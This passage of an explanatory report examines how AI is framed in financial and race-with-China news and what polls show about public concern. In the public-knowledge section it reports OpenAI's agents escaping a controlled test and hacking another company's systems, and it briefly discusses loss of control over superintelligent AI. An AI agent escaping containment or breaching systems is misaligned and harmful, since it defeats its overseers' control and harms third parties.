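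In all of these cases, the disputed claim was about what a product could already do. A prediction that AI will replace most accountants by 2030 is harder to prosecute, because nobody can yet show that it is false. American law also shields many forecasts by listed companies from investors' lawsuits if the company adds suitable warnings. Financial regulators can therefore act against some false claims about AI, but they do so to protect investors and have little power over the bold forecasts that make headlines.

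### The DeepSeek fall of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several math and coding tests. Anyone could download it for free. News stories reported this result alongside a training cost of about $5.6 million, far less than American companies were spending. By the following weekend, DeepSeek's app topped the free app chart in Apple's US App Store.

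Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17 percent on 27 January. It lost about $590 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. The Nasdaq fell 3.1 percent, and shares in power companies that hoped to supply data centres also dropped sharply. Most reports gave the same explanation, that if DeepSeek could build a leading model so cheaply, AI companies would need far fewer chips. Some investors and politicians also saw the model as a Chinese challenge to American leadership.

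The $5.6 million figure was real, but it covered much less than many readers supposed. It came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated what the final training run would have cost if each chip were rented for $2 an hour, and said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips, so it was not comparable to an American company's annual budget. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

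The prediction about chips was wrong, at least for the next year and a half. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta increased their spending on data centres in 2025. Nvidia's shares regained almost 9 percent the day after the fall and passed their earlier price in June, and the company was worth $5 trillion by the end of October. Some commentators had argued at the time that cheaper AI would be used more and so raise demand for chips, and events so far fit their argument better.

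But investors were right to take cheap rivals seriously. Chip shares fell again in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another low-cost model. The European Central Bank now lists competition from cheaper models among the risks to AI valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

The timing suggests that publicity contributed to the fall. DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier, in December, and R1 had been available for a week, but prices dropped only once the app was famous and the story was widely covered. But engineers needed a few days to check how good R1 was, and professional investors may have waited for their assessment, so this one case is not enough to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the news itself.

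### Reports of a bubble

By autumn 2025, many financial reporters were asking whether AI was a bubble, with prices far above what future profits could justify. They wrote a great deal about circular deals, in which a supplier finances its own customer. In September, for example, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. Such deals produce real sales, but those sales are poor evidence that anyone else wants the product.

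Officials gave similar warnings. In October 2025 the Bank of England judged that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, thought a bust was possible but unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, because companies had not financed the boom with debt.

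A year later that reassurance no longer held. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported a Bank of England estimate that large technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing made the true demand for AI hard to gauge. *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reported a speech in which the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said the danger had spread beyond highly priced shares to record borrowing and opaque financing. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee also pointed to the risk, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI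 bubble* (2026).

By then prices were falling. The Nasdaq-100 index reached a record on 6 October 2026, and on 25 November it was briefly 20 percent lower. The fall fits the warnings but does not show that officials could predict its timing. The ECB had been warning of a bubble in American technology shares for at least two years, according to Reuters' *ECB flags AI valuations, bond stress and fund losses as main risks* (2026). An investor who sold at the first warning would have missed large gains. Inflation, rising interest rates and new tariffs also hurt shares that autumn.

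Reporters who wrote about an AI boom or an AI bubble were judging AI by whether investors would get their money back, which is a poor guide to what the technology can do. Many people lost their savings on internet shares in 2000, but the internet still changed most industries. Readers who take falling AI shares as proof that AI was mostly hype may also stop worrying about its dangers, even though a system that loses money for its owners can still cause serious harm.

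### What officials may take from market news

No study appears to have tested whether financial coverage of AI affects government attention to it, so any link is an inference. The nearest evidence is Schiff's study of social media, in which economic but not ethical discussion of AI influenced policymakers' agendas. If officials respond to the press in the same way, steady reporting on investment and share prices would draw their attention to growth and financial stability and leave less time for safety. They would also have a motive to avoid rules that might be blamed for a market fall. To test this, researchers could compare the questions legislators ask about AI in the weeks after a sharp fall in share prices with those they ask after a safety incident.

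Central banks are a weak test of whether media coverage affects government attention, because they are already responsible for financial stability and have their own data on debts and prices. But they do use the press. For its November review, the ECB tracked the threat to oil supplies with an index built from news articles. It also cautioned that markets could fall if news about AI adoption disappointed, so the ECB has a reason to watch coverage even when it doubts the claims.

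Officials who worry about financial stability can also pay attention to AI safety. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, counted a loss of public trust in AI among the risks to financial stability. Milliken and Seers' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* describes a report the Bank published later in November, which covered both stretched share prices and risks from the most advanced AI models. Bailey called for countries, China in particular, to cooperate in testing new models before and after release, though his appeal was not binding. On the same day, the Bank set out plans to loosen capital requirements for British lenders that do most of their business at home.

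## How AI is reported as a race between countries and companies

The competition frame presents AI as a race between companies or between countries. The competitors are usually companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in financial news, and the United States and China in political news. Some events fit both versions, such as when the Chinese company DeepSeek challenged American companies by releasing R1.

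The effect of regulation on competition depends on who the competitors are. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each cut short their safety tests for fear that a rival will release a model first. An American law that requires the same tests of all three would delay them all, so none would fall behind the others. But the law wouldn't slow a Chinese company's work in China. People who worry mostly about competition between companies can therefore see regulation as a remedy, while those who worry mostly about competition between countries may see the same law as a handicap.

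### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Two months later, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race framing by the AI news site Transformer, dates American fears of losing to China to the Chinese plan. The Atlantic ran a sponsored article in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

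Technology executives soon cited competition with China when asking for government money or arguing against regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

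Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that both a real race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's ambitions and companies' competition for scarce researchers. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, predicted many AI arms races among countries and armed groups, rather than the contest between the United States and China that the mainstream media suggested.

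American AI policy came to centre on the race with China. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

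Donald Trump also treated AI as a race but drew different conclusions from it. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, and his adviser David Sacks said the model proved Trump right. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" on its cover, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In September 2026, as leaders of AI companies called for slower development, Trump insisted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

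### How often the press uses the frame

The largest count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million English-language articles published between 2012 and 2020 by 325 US news sources, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It then looked for phrases typical of four frames: competition, AI as a source of wealth, AI as a replacement for human workers, and autonomous weapons. For competition, it searched for terms such as "arms race", "rivalry" and "Sputnik" within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

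| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, and was used about as often in 2020 as the other three combined. But only 2.6 percent of the AI articles contained any of the four. Most of the rest were routine reports on companies, advertisements for products or passing mentions of AI. As a share of AI articles, the competition frame peaked in 2015, fell and then levelled off, so readers saw more race stories by 2020 mainly because coverage of AI had grown.

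The search probably missed many uses. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 of the articles in which it had found no frame, and six contained one. At that rate, the search would have missed nearly 3,000 articles, almost as many as it found, and the true share would be closer to 5 percent, which is still small. Searching for words that appear near each other can also count irrelevant articles, such as a notice about an AI competition for schoolchildren.

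Companies supplied many of these articles themselves. Three services that distribute press releases, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, accounted for about 30 percent of the uses of the competition frame. But they published about 43 percent of all AI articles, so the frame was less common in press releases than in other articles. The New York Times used it in nearly 3 percent of its AI articles, about three times the rate for press releases.

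The 1.3 percent figure combines races between countries with races between companies. Competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation, which suggests that many of them were about business. The database also left out the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, and it ends before ChatGPT, the chip controls and DeepSeek, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the frame's share of AI news today.

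### How a race becomes an argument against rules

Suppose a senator is considering a bill to make developers test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. An opponent urges her to vote no, arguing that the tests will delay American models, that the country with the best models will gain a lasting lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than any accident the tests might prevent. The argument depends on all three claims. If the tests cause little delay, or if a lead doesn't last, the bill would not give China a lasting lead.

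In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes each claim. He argues that clear rules can speed up innovation because companies know what they may do and investors face less uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where a review of the evidence found that rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is loose, because a car maker can sell a cleaner car, while an AI company may gain nothing it can sell from a test for weapons knowledge. Rules also differ in how much they slow developers. A few weeks of testing may hardly matter to a developer that spends months on a model, but a legal pause is meant to cause delay.

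Abiri questions whether speed decides the winner, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. An advantage that disappears so quickly is hardly worth a permanent loss of safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who believe a lead could be decisive. They expect AI systems eventually to do most AI research. The country ahead at that point would improve its systems faster than anyone else, so even a small lead would keep growing. It could then develop weapons that neutralised its rivals' defences, perhaps including their nuclear deterrents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive.

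If they are right, China's success in catching up so far is weak evidence of what will happen after that point. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning, accepts in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that such a turning point is plausible. But in a passage that Transformer quotes, he objects to the story that the two countries are already racing towards it, calling it a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling. The dispute is partly about a turning point that nobody has yet observed and partly about what China is doing now.

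Whether losing the race would be worse than the risks of racing depends on what those risks are. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Rendall and colleagues reply that a race would create three dangers. The United States might lose. A country that expected to fall behind might start a war, or hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI to save time. People might also lose control of an AI far more intelligent than they are, and winning the race would then not protect the country that built it. Those who favour racing generally assume that the winner will be able to control its AI. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can reasonably fear Chinese dominance more, and much of the disagreement over how fast to develop AI comes from different estimates of that risk.

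### Whether China is racing

Critics of the race frame say American officials misread China. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is mainly about using AI across industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need to do. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

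Published plans are limited evidence because a government can leave out its most sensitive projects. Companies may also race without instructions from the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The critics have good evidence that China's official priorities differ from America's, but much less evidence about what China would do if it came to believe AGI was near.

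If China isn't racing yet, American talk of a race might persuade it to start. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical model of rival states, gives some support to this worry. In the model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Race talk that increased hostility could weaken this restraint. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's plan made it harder to argue for safeguards in China. This is one person's remark, and it doesn't show whether Chinese policy changed.

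Several of these critics have worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from separate researchers would be. The history in Transformer draws on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two of the three people who wrote the 2026 paper on superintelligence also wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

### The rivalry is also real

A government that ignored the competition would be careless. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to an article in Foreign Affairs, so the United States has a large advantage that it could lose. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, argues that DeepSeek's success ended the belief in secure American leadership and changed the basis of the competition. Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018)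 already accepted that the great powers were competing over military AI, but rejected the label "arms race" as too narrow. Abiri agrees that AI raises real problems of national security.

One argument for developing AGI quickly doesn't depend on winning the race. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals' systems can do and may miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. Her argument is weaker if the first AGI systems are hard to control, because faster development would also leave less time to learn how to control them.

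The race frame can describe the world ("China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030") or prescribe a policy ("So Congress should drop the testing bill"). The prescription follows only if rules slow development, speed decides the winner and losing is worse than the risk of going without those rules. An earlier CSET study, *Mainframes*, made a similar distinction in more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, recording whether each use of the frame explained the state of the world, urged a change or criticised the frame itself. Most uses were explanations, but calls for change and criticism made up a growing share. In the United States, those who used the frame to urge change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Chatham House (2023) similarly argued that "race" may be acceptable as a turn of phrase in a strategy but causes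 trouble once officials have to put ethical safeguards into practice.

People who agree that there is a race may still want opposite policies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military victory from economic victory. A government preparing for a war fought with AI would keep its chips and models from its rival and from any country that might pass them on, while one seeking economic supremacy would want as many countries as possible to buy its products. Sacks described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted tighter export controls. Each position also suited the company's business. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, some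 of the strongest objections came from national security experts who also wanted to beat China.

### What the public makes of the argument

Americans have mostly rejected the race argument when pollsters put it to them directly. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter regulation of AI. Vox reported that a majority rejected all five versions of the argument that it is better for "us" than for China to have powerful AI. For example, 67 percent of voters said the United States should restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk that American companies fall behind China, while only 14 percent disagreed.

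Sampling error is unlikely to explain a margin that wide, but the wording may have contributed to it. The sponsor wanted a case for regulation, and people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. Respondents also gave up nothing by choosing restriction. A voter who had just watched a month of advertisements about Chinese weapons might answer differently. The poll is also three years old and predates DeepSeek's fame.

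A more recent poll, from October 2026, had no such sponsor. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked Americans how important various aims should be for the government's handling of AI. Slightly fewer than half said competing with China was extremely or very important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Competing with China had the least support of the six aims in the article. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it important, so Trump's warnings about China fit the views of his own voters better than those of the country as a whole.

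Respondents to the AP-NORC question could call both human control and competition with China extremely important, so their answers don't show which they would favor if a bill put the two in conflict. The 2023 poll described such a conflict, but everyone in it heard about China, so it can't show how many people changed their minds because of the race argument. Researchers could measure that directly with a survey experiment, describing a testing law to two random groups, telling only one that the law might help China, and comparing support for it. A third group could hear about both China and the dangers of a race, since voters in a real campaign would probably hear both.

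### Where the frame sends official attention

The competition frame has led governments to do a good deal about AI, though much of it is not about making AI safer. Abhivardhan (2026) lists export controls, blacklists, investment restrictions and subsidies as core tools of the contest between the United States and China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that presenting AI as an arms race wins American AI companies the patronage of their own government and potentially of others.

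Export controls are binding, but they limit where Nvidia may sell its chips and don't require OpenAI or Anthropic to test a model before releasing it. The race frame can therefore lead to strict regulation of trade in AI hardware while making it harder to regulate domestic AI companies. Companies can also use it to support requests that have little to do with safety. OpenAI, for example, cited competition with China when it asked the Trump administration to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

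It is less clear whether the race frame has stopped a safety law. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the main reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban said that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Legislators don't always act on the race argument, even though it is popular in Washington. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) counts geopolitics among the three most prominent frames in American AI policy.

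This makes government attention to AI hard to interpret from totals alone. In May 2025 the Senate commerce committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", about how to strengthen American computing and innovation. In a simple tally of AI hearings, it counts as much as a hearing on whether developers can control their models.

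## What the public knows, fears and ranks as important

Surveys can measure what people know about AI, how worried they are about it (concern) and how important they find it compared with other issues (salience). Concern and salience can differ widely. In September 2026, most Americans were worried about AI, but only about 1% named technology as the country's most important problem.

### What people know

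Most pollsters who ask about knowledge of AI let people rate their own. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center (2025), a polling organisation in Washington, asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI. A median of 34 percent said they had heard or read a lot, 47 percent a little and 14 percent nothing at all. Someone who has seen many headlines about chatbots can truthfully answer "a lot" without knowing that chatbots can make up facts.

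Few surveys test what people know about AI. In December 2022, Pew asked roughly 11,000 Americans to pick out everyday uses of AI, and only three in ten got all six questions right. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 93 percent of people had heard of driverless cars, but only 18 percent knew that governments could use AI to assess welfare claims.

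People who use AI a lot may overrate their knowledge of it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults and reports the researcher Katherine Ognyanova's view that use seems to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. About half of American adults had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, although Pew changed the question in between. Yet Americans' ratings of their own knowledge hardly changed between April 2025 and March 2026 in Quinnipiac University Poll surveys (2026).

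People also mean different things by "AI". For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults to name the first technology that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, while 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. People who are asked in a poll whether AI is dangerous may therefore be judging different things, such as ChatGPT or a film.

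In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. No major poll appears to have tested how many people knew about this. The nearest evidence is a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In it, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news. A pollster could check by listing several events, including an invented one, and asking respondents which had happened.

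### What people fear

The AP-NORC poll that asked about competition with China surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent at about the right pace and 8 percent too slowly. About 8 in 10 wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many wanted it to give priority to protecting workers.

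More US voters see AI as a threat to workers than as a risk to humanity's future. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, conducted over six days ending on 5 October, 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, and 62 percent said it could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Illegal immigration was seen as a threat to workers by 60 percent, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

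Many Americans are also more afraid of what people will do with AI than of what AI will do by itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more worried about autonomous agents. Still, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

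These fears don't match the balance of news coverage. Fewer than 3 percent of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected up to October 2024 mentioned extinction or loss of control. Yet most Americans polled in 2023 already said AI could threaten civilization. A few alarming stories may have been enough to persuade them, or they may have got the idea from films. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, brought up *The Terminator* himself, though his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

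### Little change after a year of incidents

In October 2026, 62 percent of voters feared for humankind, which Reuters reported was roughly the same share as in August 2025. Reuters/Ipsos has asked similar questions in three polls.

| Poll | People asked | Claim, as reported | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,415 adults | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| August 2025 | 4,446 adults | AI could risk the future of humankind | 58% |
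| October 2026 | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |

The rise from 58 to 62 percent is not good evidence that fear grew. The August 2025 figure, from Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*, covers all adults, including people who aren't registered to vote. Reuters correctly compared voters with voters, but even then a small difference could be due to chance. The margin of error for registered voters in a large June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll was 1.7 percentage points (Ipsos, 2026), so two polls of that size would have to differ by about 2.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

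The wording of poll questions also matters, because news reports paraphrase it. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67 percent of the August 2025 sample expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Anyone who mistook this question for the one asked in October would conclude that fear had fallen by five points.

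The incidents could have made an impression without changing the figure. The survey question was about what AI could do, so a voter who already thought in 2025 that it could escape human control had no way to agree more strongly after OpenAI's agents did something of the kind, even if she was now angrier or readier to change her vote. The flat figure does suggest that the incidents persuaded few of the people who had disagreed or been unsure, unless others became less worried and cancelled out the change.

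In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and was 53 percent in late September. Most of the change in opinion therefore came before the summer. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but the September poll had only 1,277 respondents, so chance could explain the difference.

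In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. But the two polls can't show whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same, because they differ in how many people they left undecided. In Pew's poll, 16 percent said they were unsure, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll left almost nobody undecided. Without the unsure, Pew's figure would have been about 75 percent.

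To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same questions of similar samples before and after the incidents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could provide the "before" results. Annenberg asked a core set of questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The second survey ended on 19 July, before OpenAI disclosed the hacking.

### Differences between parties and ages

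In May 2023, Republicans seemed more worried about AI than Democrats. Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) reported that 70 percent of 2020 Trump voters were concerned about the threat to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Biden voters. By September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so this is only weak evidence that the gap between the parties has reversed.

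The evidence of a reversal in trust is stronger. In 2024, 54 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the share had risen to 74 percent among Democrats and fallen to 61 percent among Republicans. As WHIO pointed out, a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president in between. Many people were therefore probably judging the president as much as AI policy. Even so, majorities in both parties supported stricter regulation in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll (80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans).

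Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. About 4 in 10 Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on it, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. In April, Fox News (2026) had reported that 51 percent of voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46 percent the Republicans. Almost everyone had to pick a party in that question, so the results don't show how many people had no real preference.

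Young Americans use AI most and are also the most pessimistic about it. In Pew's February survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. But 48 percent of the under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, more than the 37 percent of people aged 50 and over who did. The survey gives little support to companies that expect people to stop worrying once they have tried AI, though young people may also be worried because they have longer careers ahead of them.

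### Wording, volunteers and sponsors

People will agree with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI in the same survey. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 65.9 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits, and 59.4 percent agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. At least a quarter must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a campaigner who quoted only one figure could make the public look enthusiastic or alarmed.

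The answers a poll offers can change its result by about 20 points. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 percent said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. A Quinnipiac poll published days later offered four options for the pace of development. Forty-seven percent chose to slow down, and another 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, for a total of 77 percent.

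Pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. Pew writes to randomly chosen home addresses and invites people to join a panel, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection (Pew Research Center, 2025). The Ipsos panel behind the August 2025 poll was also a random sample. YouGov instead chose the respondents for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer. Pollsters can correct for the number of women or graduates among the volunteers, but they can't easily correct for an unusual interest in technology.

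Some volunteers also click through surveys without reading them, often to earn a small reward. In one Pew experiment, 12 percent of the under-30s in an opt-in sample claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Such bogus answers can badly distort estimates of rare opinions and of young people's views, but they matter less when 80 percent of a sample gives the same answer. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), which covers 1,007 likely voters from web panels, gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. That margin accounts only for chance variation, not for the ways volunteers differ from everyone else.

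The AI Policy Institute, which published that poll, campaigns for stricter regulation, and one question in the poll gives background information before asking for an opinion. The Future of Life Institute, which ran its own survey in 2025, also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Google, which sells AI, paid for an Ipsos survey in 21 countries. A sponsor can influence results without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. On regulation, however, pollsters without a campaign get similar results. Quinnipiac, for example, found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent would not.

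### How important people find AI

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to care more about AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the problems that worried them. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) argued that concern about AI was close to entering the mainstream, because people expected AI to worsen things they already cared about, such as relationships and their children's job prospects. The prediction was reasonable, though the foundation has an interest in making it.

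Gallup's most-important-problem question is a harder test, because respondents have to think of an answer themselves. According to *Most Important Problem*, fewer than 0.5 percent of Americans gave an answer about the advancement of computers or technology in each of May, June and July 2026, and 1 percent did in August and September. In a poll of 1,000 people, that is a rise from at most four to about ten. Two polls are only weak evidence of a real change, and AI remained a very small issue on this measure about two months before the midterm elections.

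Polls from May 2026 show most clearly the gap between this result and the high levels of concern. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), written for Fox News, reported that 40 percent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said it was very urgent. If the same 1,000 people had answered both Fox's question and Gallup's, about 770 would have called AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but fewer than five would have named technology as the country's top problem.

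The comparison is rough because Gallup surveys all adults, not only voters, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Fox's pollsters named the topic, and respondents could call AI regulation urgent without calling inflation less urgent. A legislator could expect few voters to object to a law on AI or to punish her for not passing one.

Gallup's figure probably understates the importance of AI. If a driver with Theusch's fears told Gallup that the biggest problem was jobs, the interviewer would presumably record an economic answer. The same could happen if a homeowner complained about her electricity bill, even if she blamed a new data centre for it. AI can influence votes through these older issues even when polls don't record it as a separate one.

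When pollsters offer a list that includes AI, more people choose it. In a poll that Gizmodo reported in spring 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues for American voters. It had risen more than any other issue over the previous year and had passed guns, climate change and abortion. In June, GZERO Media (2026) described a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. But asking about the next five years favours AI, because people who can't pay their rent now may still expect AI to be a serious problem by 2031.

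Ipsos' *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026) found that 47 percent of American voters at the end of August said the cost of living would be the single most important factor in their vote. AI had become more important to voters since Seismic's survey, but it had started from a very low level.

### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Across 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited, and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited.

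Pew repeated the question in 37 countries between February and May 2026, before the summer's incidents. The median share who were mainly concerned was 37 percent, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026). The two medians cover different sets of countries, so the rise of three points may not reflect a change of opinion. Hungary was typical of Europe, with 39 percent mainly concerned. Half of Hungarians expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and more than a quarter weren't sure. Among Americans, 71 percent expected a reduction. People in richer countries were generally more likely to expect job losses.

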